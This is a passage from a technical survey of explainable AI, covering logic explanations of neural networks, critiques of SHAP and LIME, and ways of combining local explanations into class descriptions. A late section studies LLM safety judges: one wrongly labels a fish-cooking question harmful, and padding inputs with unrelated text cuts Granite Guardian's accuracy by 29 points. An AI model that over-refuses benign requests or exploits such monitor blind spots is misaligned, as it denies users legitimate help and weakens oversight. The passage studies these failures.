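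Ciravegna and colleagues compared their networks with decision trees of at most five levels on four tasks: predicting whether intensive-care patients would survive, predicting whether a country is an electoral democracy, telling even digits from odd, and identifying 200 species of birds. The lengths in the table are the number of terms in each explanation after it is rewritten as conjunctions joined by "or".

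| Task | Accuracy, tree | Accuracy, μ network | Fidelity, μ network's formulas | Length, tree | Length, μ network's formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 77.5% | 80.0% | 88.4% | 66.6 | 15.8 |
| Democracies | 85.6% | 90.4% | 94.7% | 30.2 | 9.1 |
| Even or odd | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 47.5 | 80.5 |
| Birds | 81.6% | 92.2% | 95.2% | 45.9 | 14.7 |

On three of the four tasks, the μ network was more accurate than the tree and its formulas were much shorter. But a tree's rules always match its predictions, while the μ network's formula disagreed with the network on more than 10% of intensive-care patients. The entropy-based networks had only 79.1% fidelity on the intensive-care task, compared with 90.9% on the democracy task and over 99% on the other two.

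The bird figures are harder to interpret because high fidelity may mean little on this task. If one counts agreement separately for each of the 200 species, a formula that never applies would still agree with the network on about 99.5% of birds for a typical species.

The ψ network, a design similar to Towell and Shavlik's, had the lowest fidelity. Each unit takes only a few inputs, and a formula is extracted from each unit and combined with the others. The resulting formulas matched the network in only 51.6% of intensive-care cases and 77.3% at best. An error in one unit's formula carries over to every formula that uses it, which may partly explain the low fidelity. The strict limits on inputs also made these networks hard to train.

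Some of the intensive-care formulas show why a fidelity of 88% may not be enough. One of the best rules from a μ network predicts death exactly when a patient has had a stroke, is old and does not have atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat). A μ network trained to imitate a black box on the same data gave a rule that predicts death only for stroke patients who have atrial fibrillation and meet two further conditions. The difference could come from the networks or from the extraction. Either way, doctors who each saw only one of the rules would get opposite impressions of how atrial fibrillation affects the prediction.

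### Following the active units

A third design by Ciravegna and colleagues keeps the whole network and simplifies it separately for each object. A ReLU unit passes its sum through unchanged when it is on and contributes nothing when it is off, so once we know which units are on, everything up to the output is a single weighted sum of the inputs. The method computes the weights of this sum, keeps the inputs with the largest weights and forms the object's conjunction from them.

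For A in the two-unit loan network, the sum is just E − D. The explanation is "E and no D", which is one of A's sufficient reasons. But another network computes the same policy with three units:

score = ReLU(E) + ReLU(D + H − 1) − ReLU(E + D − 1)

For A, the second and third units receive exactly zero and are off, so the sum is just E. The explanation becomes "E", which is not sufficient on its own because debt, despite having no weight in A's sum, can switch on the third unit and change the sum. Ciravegna and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation from this design may reveal little about the full network or the rest of the class. On the intensive-care data, the design's formulas had a fidelity of 75.6%.

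A correct explanation must therefore account for the conditions under which the weighted sum applies. *Triadic Concept Analysis for Logic Interpretation of Simple Artificial Networks* (Schmitt, 2026) does this by grouping the objects that share an on/off pattern into one cell of the input space. With one layer of ReLU units, each cell is convex and the network is linear within it.

### From weights to logic trees

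Each input to Schmitt's networks stands for a minterm rather than a single attribute. A minterm is a conjunction that contains every attribute, either as it is or negated. Its value for an object is the product of the degrees to which the attributes hold, using 1 minus the degree for each negated attribute. For any object, the values of all minterms add up to 1.

Schmitt's example has two attributes, a and b. The first object has degrees 0.8 and 0.1, and the second has 0.5 and 0.6. Both fall into the same cell, where the network has one weight for each minterm:

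| Minterm | First object | Second object | Weight | Rounded weight | In binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no a, no b | 0.18 | 0.20 | −8 | 0 | 00 |
| no a, b | 0.02 | 0.30 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| a, no b | 0.72 | 0.20 | 6 | 3 | 11 |
| a, b | 0.08 | 0.30 | 2 | 2 | 10 |

Multiplying values by weights gives the first object a score of 3.1 and the second 1.1. The threshold is 2, so only the first belongs to the class.

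The method next rescales the weights to start at zero and rounds them down to whole numbers with a fixed number of binary digits, two in this example. The scores become 2.38 and 2.10, and the threshold, adjusted in the same way, becomes 2.36. The classes stay the same, but the first object's score now exceeds the threshold by only 0.02. Each additional digit halves the rounding error.

The weights of all the cells now form a three-dimensional block of 0s and 1s, indexed by cell, minterm and binary digit. Triadic concept analysis, which extends formal concept analysis to three dimensions, finds the largest sub-blocks containing only 1s. Schmitt's algorithm selects a sub-block with the highest total value, sets its 1s to 0 and repeats until no 1s are left. In the example, it first takes both digits of "no a, b" and "a, no b", with a value of 3 for each minterm. The remaining 1 belongs to "a,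 b" and has a value of 2.

Each sub-block becomes a logic tree for its set of minterms. The score in this cell is then

3 × (exactly one of a and b) + 2 × (both a and b),

where each bracket is the sum of the corresponding minterm values. For the first object, this gives 3 × 0.74 + 2 × 0.08 = 2.38, as before. If an object in this cell has only degrees of 0 and 1, it belongs to the class exactly when one of the two attributes is present but not the other.

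The logic trees in this method contribute to a weighted vote, much like the conjunctions in a Tsetlin machine, so satisfying one tree is not enough to place an object in a class. For example, an object can completely satisfy "both a and b" and still score only 2, which is below the threshold. Explaining a decision in a cell therefore requires combining all the trees that apply to that cell.

### The blood-donation test

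Schmitt tested the method on 356 people, half of whom had donated blood. The attributes were the time since the last donation, the number of donations, the total amount of blood and the time since the first donation. The network, with 16 inputs and five ReLU units, reached 74% accuracy. Five cells contained 305 of the 356 people. Converting the weights to seven binary digits left the accuracy at 74%.

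Schmitt computed Shapley values, which divide the change in the weights among the attributes, separately for each of the five cells. A high number of donations counted strongly towards the class in one cell (0.095) and strongly against it in another (−0.119). The time since the last donation also changed sign between cells. A single set of importance scores would not show these differences.

Four logic trees cover all five cells, with accuracies of 70% to 72% on the people in those cells. Schmitt concludes that four trees are enough to approximate the network's accuracy. The simplest tree is a single conjunction: a recent last donation, many donations, a large amount of blood and a recent first donation. It covers cells with 180 people and is right about 70% of them, but it identifies only 9% of the donors. These figures imply that about two thirds of the 180 were not donors, so predicting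 "no" for everyone would have been right about 67% of the time, only slightly less often than the tree. The figures also don't measure how closely the trees match the network's predictions.

Two of the other trees are too complicated to interpret easily, so Schmitt examines their paths one by one. Several paths combine few donations with a large amount of blood, which should hardly ever occur together. These paths still affect the score because a person can meet each condition partly. Someone halfway up both scales, for example, meets "few donations and much blood" to a degree of 0.25. A path that seems to describe a type of person may therefore not match any real group of people.

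The method's main limit is the number of inputs, which is 2ⁿ for n attributes, so twenty attributes require more than a million. Yes-or-no attributes also leave the network little to learn, because each input already represents a full combination of attribute values. The loan network would have 16 inputs, and exactly one of them would be 1 for each applicant, so a single weight per input could reproduce the table without hidden units. The method is more useful when attributes have degrees, but even then the network is given the conjunctions as inputs and doesn't have to learn them.

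### Regions with a guaranteed class

Automated solvers can prove that an explanation has no exceptions, but they have been limited to small networks because the proofs take so long. In *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026) speed up the solvers by using the on/off pattern of the neurons for the object. They define an explanation as any formula that at least one object satisfies and that guarantees the class, so it is also a class-sufficient condition. The formula can relate attributes to each other, such as "x₂ is at most x₁ + x₃", instead of fixing each one separately.

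The method starts with constraints that encode the network, the object's values and the claim that the object has a different class. These constraints contradict each other, and the solver produces a proof of the contradiction. From this proof, the solver can derive a formula called a Craig interpolant, which follows from the object's values, rules out every other class and contains only input attributes. This takes one query, whereas the deletion algorithm needs one for every attribute.

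Extraction is difficult because each ReLU unit may be on or off, so the number of cases can double with every unit. Kolárik and colleagues reduce this difficulty in two ways. They can guide the solver to try the object's own on/off pattern first, which saves time without excluding any cases. They can also fix some or all of the units in that pattern, which removes cases, and add the conditions for the pattern to the explanation so that it remains correct.

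One of their examples has three attributes, each ranging from 0 to 4, and two units:

h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ + x₃)  
h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃)

The network returns class 1 if h₁ is at least 4h₂. For the object (1, 1, 3), h₁ is 5 and h₂ is 0, so the class is 1. Keeping h₁ positive and h₂ at zero, as they are for this object, requires 2x₁ + x₃ > 0 and x₂ ≤ x₁ + x₃. Every object that meets both conditions is therefore assigned class 1.

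These conditions cover five sixths of the space of possible objects. Class 1 covers about 91%, because it also contains objects such as (1, 2.5, 1), for which the second unit is on but too weak to change the class. Any two of the object's three values form a sufficient reason, but such a reason fixes both values exactly, so it covers only a line through the space.

For A, fixing the units gives "E and no D" in both loan networks. In the three-unit network, the third unit stays off when E + D ≤ 1, which rules out debt for anyone with a job. The explanation that used only the weights lacked this condition. However, an explanation that fixes every unit of the two-unit network cannot be "E and H", because an applicant with a job, debt and a good credit history switches the first unit off and the second on. A reason that applies across several cells does not appear in any one of them, and the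 same is true of the leaves of a decision tree.

Kolárik and colleagues tested the method on 100 objects from each of five datasets. Three datasets contained images, with 784 or 3,072 inputs, and two contained medical records, with 13 or 15 inputs. The networks had 50 units per hidden layer, with up to 14 layers for images and up to eight for medical records. Each explanation had a time limit of five to fifteen minutes, depending on the dataset. Without guiding or fixing, the solver never finished for networks with more than four layers.

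Fixing every unit was fastest for the medical data and traffic signs, but it timed out on deeper networks for the other images. A mixed strategy usually came first or second. It makes a small change to the object that alters its class, then fixes only the units that did not switch on or off as a result. More of the methods timed out with 200 units per layer.

For heart-attack networks with one to four layers, every explanation found by guiding alone lay within the one found by fixing all the units, even though fixing units confines an explanation to a single cell and would be expected to narrow it. Kolárik and colleagues suggest that the cells are large enough to contain general explanations, and that the simpler constraints inside them are easier for the solver to generalise. The comparison used a cautious form of interpolation that stays close to the object, so it doesn't show that the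 widest possible explanation fits into one cell.

The formulas are too long to read. Each can take up tens or hundreds of megabytes, compared with a few kilobytes for explanations from VeriX, an earlier tool that treats attributes separately. Other programs have to turn the formulas into something a person can use, such as a picture showing how far the pixels of a digit can darken before the guarantee no longer holds. Each formula also starts from a single object, so describing the whole class would require combining many of them, which the next section covers.

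### Large networks

In these solver tests with 50 units per layer, the largest networks had about 700 hidden units, while current language models have billions of weights. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic introduced attribution graphs for such models. They train a more interpretable substitute for parts of the model. The substitute's units, called features, tend to respond to recognisable things, and the researchers trace how the active features influence each other and the output. Each graph explains the response to a single prompt, with no guarantee that the explanation holds for other prompts, and may be wrong where the substitute differs from the model. The researchers also examined connections that don't depend on the prompt, but many of these are hard to interpret because they link features that are rarely or never active together.

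Hirth and Hanika (2022), in *Conceptual Views of Neural Networks*, seek a global description of image classifiers. They record how strongly each image activates the units in the last hidden layer, and how strongly each unit counts towards each class. A simple classifier that compares images and classes by these numbers agreed with ResNet152V2 on 99.9% of 100,000 test images, but with the more compact MobileNetV1 on only 57.5%. Measuring angles instead of straight-line distances reduced the ResNet152V2 figure to 31.4%. To obtain logical explanations, they apply a threshold to each unit and analyse the resulting table with formal concept analysis. The predicates are statements such as "unit 212 is above its threshold", and translating them into terms a person understands requires further knowledge about the images.

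## Can explanations of single objects be added up into a description of a class?

Many explanation methods explain one object at a time, so using them to describe a class requires explaining many objects and combining the results. Importance scores look easiest to combine because they can be averaged, but the meaning of the average depends on what the score for a single object measures.

### Fitting a weighted sum around one object

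Ribeiro and colleagues published LIME in 2016, two years before Anchors. LIME makes variants of the object, runs the classifier on them and fits a simple surrogate g, usually a weighted sum, that matches the classifier as closely as possible near the object. It chooses g to minimise

Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g),

where the sum runs over the variants z, and f(z) is the classifier's output for z. The weight π(z) shrinks as z becomes less similar to the object, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, such as the number of attributes in g. The coefficients of g are the importance scores.

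For applicant A, the variants are all sixteen possible applicants, each keeping or changing each of A's four values. This example counts approval as 1 and rejection as 0, and omits the penalty. If all variants have equal weight, the best surrogate gives 0.5 for keeping A's job and 0.5 for keeping the good credit history. If each changed value divides a variant's weight by four, the scores become 0.8 and 0.2. The user chooses how quickly the weights fall as more values change, so credit history can look as important as employment or only a quarter as important.

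Debt scores zero in both versions, just like home ownership. Having no debt helps A if A loses the good credit history, but harms A if A loses the job. A weighted sum has only one coefficient for debt, and the two effects cancel.

### Dividing the output among the attributes

SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, borrows its scores from game theory. In 1953, Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide the winnings of a team among its members. SHAP treats the attributes as the team. The value of a set S of attributes is the classifier's average output over objects that share the explained object's values on S:

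val(S) = E[ f(x) | xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S ].

With n attributes in total, the score of attribute i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × ( val(S ∪ {i}) − val(S) ),

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i. The fractions make this an average over orders. One reveals the object's values one at a time, notes how much each value changes the average output, and averages these changes over every possible order.

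If all sixteen applicants are equally likely, the average output before anything is known about A is 0.5, the baseline. Home ownership never changes the average, so only the order of the other three attributes matters:

| Order | Change from E | Change from D | Change from H |
|---|---|---|---|
| E, D, H | +0.25 | +0.25 | 0 |
| E, H, D | +0.25 | 0 | +0.25 |
| D, E, H | +0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| D, H, E | +0.5 | 0 | 0 |
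| H, E, D | +0.25 | 0 | +0.25 |
| H, D, E | +0.5 | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| Average | 0.375 | 0 | 0.125 |

The scores add up to 0.5, the difference between A's output of 1 and the baseline. Debt again scores zero, because learning that A has no debt raises the chance of approval if we know only about the job and lowers it by the same amount if we know only about the credit history.

### What does a score of zero mean?

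Debt scores zero even though "no debt" belongs to one of A's two sufficient reasons. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, use such cases to criticize SHAP, and one of their examples computes the same function as the loan model. They call an attribute relevant if it occurs in at least one sufficient reason for the object's class, and they expect an attribute to score zero if and only if it is irrelevant.

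A's lack of debt is relevant but scores zero. An irrelevant attribute can also get a nonzero score. For an applicant with a good credit history but neither a job nor debt, the only sufficient reason for rejection is {no E, no D}, yet credit history scores 0.125. Huang and Marques-Silva extended the evidence to decision trees and decision diagrams in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023).

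SHAP scores can rank attributes in the wrong order. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes a model with two yes-or-no attributes that outputs 1 whenever the first is "yes". If the first is "no", the output is 1.5 or −0.5, depending on the second. For an object with "yes" on both, the first attribute alone guarantees the output, but SHAP gives it a score of 0 and the second attribute 0.25.

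This is consistent with Shapley's theory, which requires a score of zero only for a player who adds nothing to any set. Knowing the rejected applicant's credit history alone raises the average output from 0.5 to 0.75. The history stops affecting the output only once we know that the applicant has no debt. SHAP therefore explains the difference between this applicant's output and the average output, while sufficient reasons identify the attribute values that guarantee the class.

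*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) separately defines several other meanings of "unimportant". An attribute may be statistically independent of the outcome, add no information about it once all the other attributes are known, never change the function's output, or have no causal effect. If the outcome is the loan model's class in the evenly mixed population, debt is unimportant in the first sense, because the model approves half of the applicants with debt and half of those without, but important in the second, because it can decide the class of someone whose job and credit history we already know.

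Raskutti and colleagues conclude that researchers should benchmark methods against each other only if the methods are meant to measure the same thing. By that standard, the counterexamples prove that SHAP does not measure relevance, but it may still measure something useful. The critique still matters in practice because a reader who sees a zero next to "debt" may well conclude that the model ignores debt.

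*The Explanation Game* (2025) puts the blame on SHAP's value function rather than on Shapley's formula. Létoffé and colleagues describe a replacement:

val(S) = 1 if S is sufficient for the object's class, and 0 otherwise.

A's scores are then 2/3 for employment, 1/6 for debt, 1/6 for credit history and 0 for home ownership. Employment scores highest because both of A's reasons contain it. The new scores also don't depend on which numbers stand for the classes, whereas SHAP has to average those numbers even if the classes have no natural order. But the scores are never negative, so they cannot show that an attribute counted against the decision, as a good credit history does in a rejection.

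Checking whether a set is sufficient is hard for complex models, so the tool nuSHAP can instead treat a set as sufficient if no object in a sample contradicts it. The researchers ran nuSHAP and the SHAP tool on the same samples and compared their rankings of attributes. The average overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.84 for a decision tree that classifies iris flowers and 0.00 for a neural network that classifies handwritten digits, which confirms that the two scores measure different things.

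Using a sample brings back a problem that the new value function was meant to solve. In the five-applicant table from the third section, every homeowner gets a loan, so home ownership counts as sufficient on its own. Home ownership, which the model never uses, therefore gets the highest of the new scores for A, at 7/12, followed by employment at 3/12 and debt and credit history at 1/12 each.

### What averaging loses

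To describe approval in general, we can average the original SHAP scores over the approved applicants. Home ownership always scores zero, so there are four kinds:

| Approved applicant | E | D | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job, no debt, good history (A) | 0.375 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Job, no debt, no good history | 0.375 | 0.25 | −0.125 |
| Job, debt, good history | 0.125 | 0 | 0.375 |
| No job, debt, good history | −0.125 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
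| Average | 0.1875 | 0.125 | 0.1875 |

The averages show that employment and credit history matter equally, debt matters somewhat less, and home ownership doesn't matter. They don't show that employment decides the class only for applicants without debt, and credit history only for those with debt. Suppose another bank did the reverse, using employment for applicants with debt and credit history for the rest. Its averages would be the same, yet the two banks would disagree about half of all possible applicants.

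Changing the value function does not help. Employment, debt and credit history each average 1/3 when the scores are based on sufficiency. A much stricter bank that approves only applicants with a job, no debt and a good credit history would have the same averages.

Each attribute's SHAP scores average zero over all sixteen applicants, because the scores of rejected applicants cancel out those of approved ones. Practitioners therefore usually average absolute values, which gives 0.25 for employment and credit history, 0.125 for debt and 0 for home ownership. They often discard attributes with a small average.

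*How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) shows that dropping an attribute because its average SHAP value is small can be a mistake. SHAP runs the classifier on combinations of values that don't occur in the data, and the classifier's behaviour there can hide its dependence on an attribute. The paper proposes shuffling each column of the data table independently before averaging. The averages then cover these combinations too, and a small average justifies dropping the attribute.

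Shuffling makes it safer to decide whether an attribute matters, but it does not show which values have to occur together, whereas averaging within groups can. Among approved applicants without debt, employment averages 0.375 and credit history 0. Among those with debt, employment averages 0 and credit history 0.375. The loan policy is visible again, but only because we grouped the applicants by debt. Grouping them by home ownership would have left all the averages unchanged.

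Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *EMMM, Explain Me My Model! Explainable Machine Generated Text Detection in Dialogues*, use groups in a system that detects chatbots posing as customers. They divide each message by what the speaker is doing, such as stating which area a hotel should be in. The system combines word scores separately for each kind of act, then shows an operator checking a message the words that matter most for the acts in it. Yuan and colleagues call this "semi-global", and chose it because averages over a whole dataset give too little information about any single prediction.

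Another option is to look for combinations from the start. Georgara, Valoor and Ramchurn (2026) object that a ranking of attributes mixes up separate reasons, such as an unstable employment history and the combination of low income and high debt. Their method, *ProToMEx*, classifies many objects and turns each one into a "document" whose words are its attribute values and its class. A topic model, a statistical method for finding words that often occur together, then extracts the combinations that go with each class.

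Georgara and colleagues tested this on artificial data they generated from known patterns. The topics only partly resembled the patterns, with an average similarity between 0.62 and 0.82, and tended to contain extra conditions. The test compared the topics with these patterns, so it did not directly measure how well the topics describe the trained classifier.

### Choosing and grouping objects

Instead of averaging the scores, one can show a few well-chosen objects with their explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues proposed SP-LIME for this purpose together with LIME. It arranges the scores in a table with one row per object and one column per attribute, and computes the overall importance of attribute j as

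Iⱼ = √( Σ |Mᵢⱼ| ),

where Mᵢⱼ is its score for object i. An object covers the attributes for which its score is not zero. SP-LIME picks the object that covers the most importance, then the one that adds the most importance not yet covered, and continues until it reaches the number of objects the user asked for.

With the SHAP scores of the approved applicants, SP-LIME would not choose A first, because A's score for debt is zero. It would choose either someone with a job but neither debt nor a good history, or someone with debt and a good history but no job, since either one covers all three attributes. No other applicant would then add coverage, so the second choice is arbitrary. If the first applicant has a job and owns a home, the second may differ only in not owning a home, and the reader would see the rule "E and no D" twice and "D and H" not at all. SP-LIME can miss a rule in this way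 because it chooses applicants to cover attributes, not the combinations of attributes that a class description has to cover.

Grouping similar explanations can reveal strategies a classifier uses that neither averages nor a small selection would show. In 2019, Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues examined a classifier that recognised horses in photographs. They computed a heatmap of pixel importance scores for each photograph and then clustered the heatmaps. In some clusters, the scores were concentrated on a copyright tag in the corner of the picture. Many of the horse photographs in the dataset came from one source and carried its tag. When the researchers pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, the classifier classified the picture as a horse.

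Someone who looked at only a few heatmaps could easily have missed the tag, and averaging all of them would have blurred it. Clustering only sorts the heatmaps, so a person still has to recognise what the members of a cluster have in common and test whether the model depends on it, as the researchers did with the car.

*L2GTX* (Mekonnen, Longo and colleagues, 2026) combines grouping with SP-LIME's selection method to explain classifiers of time series, such as recordings of heartbeats. A local explainer alters segments of a series, identifies events such as peaks, troughs and rising or falling stretches, and fits a weighted sum that predicts the classifier's output from these events. L2GTX then merges similar events from different series, selects series that cover the most important groups, and reports the average timing and size of the events in each group.

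In one test, two neural networks classified coffee beans as Arabica or Robusta from their light spectra. The explanations for both networks highlighted the same part of the spectrum. High peaks there indicated Robusta, while lower peaks combined with troughs indicated Arabica, which agrees with what chemists had reported.

There is weaker evidence that merging loses nothing important. Mekonnen and colleagues measure "global faithfulness" as the average fit (R²) of the local explanations for the selected series. It ranged from about 0.50 to 0.83 across datasets and hardly changed when they merged events more aggressively. But this score measures the fit of the local explanations before merging, so merging can affect it only by changing which series the method selects. If merging put peaks at times 50 and 150 into one group, the summary would show a peak at 100, where no series has one, and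 the faithfulness score could stay the same.

### Joining local rules

Rules are easier to combine correctly than scores. If every local rule is a sufficient reason, joining them with "or", as Logic Explained Networks do with their conjunctions, gives a rule that is still sufficient for the class. A's two reasons give "(E and no D) or (E and H)", which covers six of the eight approved applicants and no rejected ones. Adding {D, H}, the reason for an approved applicant without a job, covers the other two. Each conjunction keeps its conditions together, so the combined rule preserves the interactions between attributes.

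This works only if the explained objects represent the whole class. In the population where one applicant in ten has debt, applicants without a job make up 5% of approvals. A random sample of twenty approved applicants has a 36% chance of including none of them (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). If it includes none, the joined rules may leave them out.

Joining rules that have exceptions can produce a less reliable rule. In the evenly mixed population, "E" and "H" each have a precision of 75%. "E or H" covers twelve applicants, of whom the model approves eight, so its precision is only 67%. Precision falls because the two rules share some of their correct cases but none of their errors.

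Rules for different classes can also conflict, as "employed, so approve" and "no good credit history, so reject" did in the second section. The model approves half of the applicants to whom both rules apply, so the combined description is wrong about half of them whichever rule takes priority.

A long list of joined rules may need to be shortened, which can introduce errors even if the local rules have none. GLocalX, which Mattia Setzu and colleagues introduced in 2021, merges local rules step by step, starting with the most similar. It generalises rules that agree on the class and narrows rules that disagree. Generalising is the risky step. For example, if a merging method kept only what A's two reasons share, it would replace two exact rules with "E", which is wrong for a quarter of employed applicants.

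### Rules about parts of images

For images, even an exact local explanation is hard to reuse, because the same pixels can show something different in another image. Rathore and Tadepalli (2025), in *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence*, translate pixels into named parts. They first search each image for small sets of regions that preserve at least 90% of the classifier's original score when everything else is blurred. Removing any region from such a set would lower the score below that threshold.

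People label the parts in a small number of images, and the method transfers these labels to similar-looking regions in the other images. A local reason is then a combination of parts, such as "head, wing and beak". To describe a class, the method repeatedly picks the combination that covers the most remaining images, until all of them are covered.

The labels are a source of error. On a set of images with known parts, the transfer labelled 84% of segments correctly. If the errors were independent, all three labels in a rule such as "head, wing and beak" would be right only about 60% of the time.

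A more basic problem is that translating regions into names changes what the rule means. The classifier recognised a bee-eater from the head, wing and beak of a particular bird, but most other birds have these parts too. Rathore and Tadepalli acknowledge that one explanation may hold for several classes, and that their descriptions are therefore not surrogates for the classifier. They measure the share of new images that the rules cover, but not how many images of other classes would fit the same rules.

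Vasu and Mangannavar (2026), in *GLARE*, store local explanations in a database instead of condensing them into a short summary. They point out that an accurate description of an image classifier may contain thousands of rules, while people usually have a specific question, such as whether the model relies on snow to recognise wolves. A language model translates the user's question into a database query, and the system returns an answer with statistics and example images.

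On 500 test questions about a classifier of scenes such as bedrooms, a version of the system with nine billion parameters wrote queries that returned the right result 95.2% of the time, compared with 74.4% for a program that looked for fixed phrases. These figures measure how well the system translates questions into queries. Even a correctly translated query returns a wrong answer, with precise statistics, if the local explanations in the database are wrong about the classifier.

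### From single judgements to a policy

Language models now often judge other models' output, for instance by labelling text as harmful or harmless. Their operators may know the instructions a judge was given, but not the policy it follows in practice. Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*, try to reconstruct this policy from individual judgements. Their local method, CLoVE, explains single judgements, and GloVE combines these explanations into a description of the policy.

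In one example, a judge wrongly labelled the question "How do I cut off the heads of some fish I am cooking?" as harmful. CLoVE first prompts a separate language model for arguments in favour of each label and condenses them into short concepts. LIME then finds the words that most influenced the judge's label, here "cut off" for harmful, and "fish" and "cooking" for harmless. Another model discards any concept that these words don't support. The resulting explanation is that the judge labelled the question harmful because of cutting off heads and distressing imagery, despite the culinary context and genuine inquiry.

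An operator can use the "despite" part to repair the judge's instructions, for example by making an exception for cooking. But the concepts come from a second model, not from the judge. CLoVE checks them against LIME's words and does not test whether adding or removing a concept changes the judgement. Any error in LIME's choice of words, or in the second model's reading of them, goes into the global policy.

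GloVE places all the concepts in a graph, with one group for each label, and links the "because" concepts in each explanation to its "despite" concepts. It then repeats the following steps:

1. Find a cluster of similar concepts within one group.
2. Ask a language model for several possible names for the cluster.
3. Use a tool called FactReasoner to estimate how likely each concept is to imply each name, and choose the name that the most concepts imply.
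4. Replace those concepts with the chosen name, which takes over all their links.

Each remaining linked concept u becomes a rule of the form "harmful if u, despite v₁, v₂, …". The rule applies if the text contains u and at least one of the opposing concepts v₁, v₂, …. A concept without links becomes the plain rule "harmful if u".

Gajcin and colleagues prove that every original link survives the merging in some form, but merging can create combinations that no local explanation contained. Suppose the judge objected to a request for a weapon despite its video-game setting, and to a request for an explosives recipe despite its chemistry-lesson setting. If GloVE merges the two requests into "dangerous instructions", the new rule also applies to a request for a weapon in a chemistry-lesson setting, which the judge may never have seen.

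This way of applying the rules has another odd consequence. If "request for a weapon" has links to opposing concepts, its rule covers a request set in a video game but not the same request without any excuse, so another rule has to cover that more obvious case.

They tested the policies on seven datasets and two judges, IBM's Granite Guardian and Meta's Llama Guard. The baseline, GELPE, collects locally important words and fits a decision tree to them. The table gives the share of texts on which each explanation agreed with the judge:

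| Dataset | Granite Guardian: GloVE | Granite Guardian: GELPE | Llama Guard: GloVE | Llama Guard: GELPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | 88% | 61% | 93% | 97% |
| BeaverTails | 71% | 71% | 73% | 73% |
| HarmBench | 98% | 34% | 97% | 99% |
| OpenAIMod | 83% | 71% | 57% | 68% |
| SafeRLHF | 84% | 56% | 70% | 61% |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 95% | 22% | 97% | 99% |
| XSTest | 74% | 52% | 60% | 63% |

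For Granite Guardian, GloVE scored higher than GELPE on six of the seven datasets and tied on BeaverTails. For Llama Guard, GloVE scored higher only on SafeRLHF, tied on BeaverTails and scored lower on the other five, although by four points or less on four of them. GELPE's average for Llama Guard was slightly higher, at 80% against 78% for GloVE.

Agreement alone is a poor measure on some of these datasets. SimpleSafetyTests consists entirely of harmful requests, so a rule that labels everything harmful would closely match any judge that catches nearly all of them. On XSTest, which includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, GELPE agreed with Llama Guard on 63% of texts, but its F1 score was only 0.08. F1 combines precision with the share of relevant cases found, so the low score suggests that GELPE almost never identified the texts that Llama Guard labeled harmful. GloVE's F1 score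 there was 0.66, but its policy still differed from Llama Guard on four texts in ten. XSTest contains the kind of borderline question for which an operator would most want to know the policy.

Another experiment tested the method without FactReasoner. For Granite Guardian on AgentHarm, agreement with the judge fell from 88% to 5%, so unchecked merging can ruin a policy. For Llama Guard on OpenAIMod, agreement rose from 56% to 73%, but the F1 score fell from 0.60 to zero. The complete method's results also varied between experiments. For Granite Guardian on OpenAIMod, its agreement was 83% in the main comparison and 74% in this experiment, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

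In another test, the researchers surrounded the OpenAIMod texts with unrelated content. Granite Guardian's accuracy fell by 29 percentage points, while that of GloVE's policy rose by four. The researchers present this as robustness, which would be an advantage if the rules were to replace the judge. But the policy fails as an explanation here because it does not show that irrelevant text can mislead the judge.

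Finally, 18 of the researchers' colleagues tried to predict how a judge would label ten XSTest prompts. The group that saw GloVE's explanations was right 60% of the time and the group that saw GELPE's was right 58%, a difference of about two answers in ninety if the groups were equal in size. Guessing would have given about 50%, and no group made predictions without explanations. Participants rated GloVE higher on every measure of satisfaction, but only the difference in perceived usefulness was statistically significant (p = 0.04). Gajcin and colleagues report that participants struggled to understand the policies, and they plan to look for simpler ones that remain faithful to the judge.

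## Is it harder to explain one decision or the whole classifier?

Whether one decision or the whole classifier is harder to explain depends on the model and on what the explanation has to contain. An explanation of the whole classifier has to hold for every possible object. For linear models, which add up weighted attributes and compare the total with a threshold, it often takes more work than an explanation of one decision. For decision trees and neural networks, explaining one decision can be harder.

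### What the complexity classes mean

Complexity theory studies how the work grows with the size of the input, here mainly the model. A problem is solvable in polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, such as n² or n³. Questions about a neural network that decides on loans illustrate four further classes:

| Class | Example | What an answer requires |
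|---|---|---|
| NP | Does the model reject any applicant with a job? | One such applicant proves "yes" |
| coNP | Do a job and a good credit history guarantee approval? | One rejected applicant with both proves "no" |
| Σ₂ᵖ (second level of the hierarchy) | Do any two of A's values guarantee A's approval? | Naming two values does not prove "yes", because one must also show that they have no exceptions, which is a coNP question |
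| #P | How many applicants with a job does the model approve? | A count of all of them |

The second level also contains Π₂ᵖ, in which the "yes" and "no" answers are swapped. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. Most computer scientists believe that NP-complete and coNP-complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, and that complete problems at the second level are harder still.

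These worst-case results imply that no algorithm is fast for every model, but the models people train may be much easier. Explaining boosted trees is hard in general, yet the solver in the fourth section found a sufficient reason for every prediction in its test, typically in under a second. However, the solvers in the fifth section often timed out on networks with a few hundred units.

The complexity class of a question also indicates how many solver calls it may need. A solver can settle a coNP question in one call, though that call may take a long time, while a question at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy may need exponentially many calls.

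### The attributes that determine every class

Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, compare local and global versions of the same explanation. Their global version of a sufficient reason is a globally sufficient attribute set, a set S such that

for all x and z in F: if xᵢ = zᵢ for all i in S, then κ(x) = κ(z).

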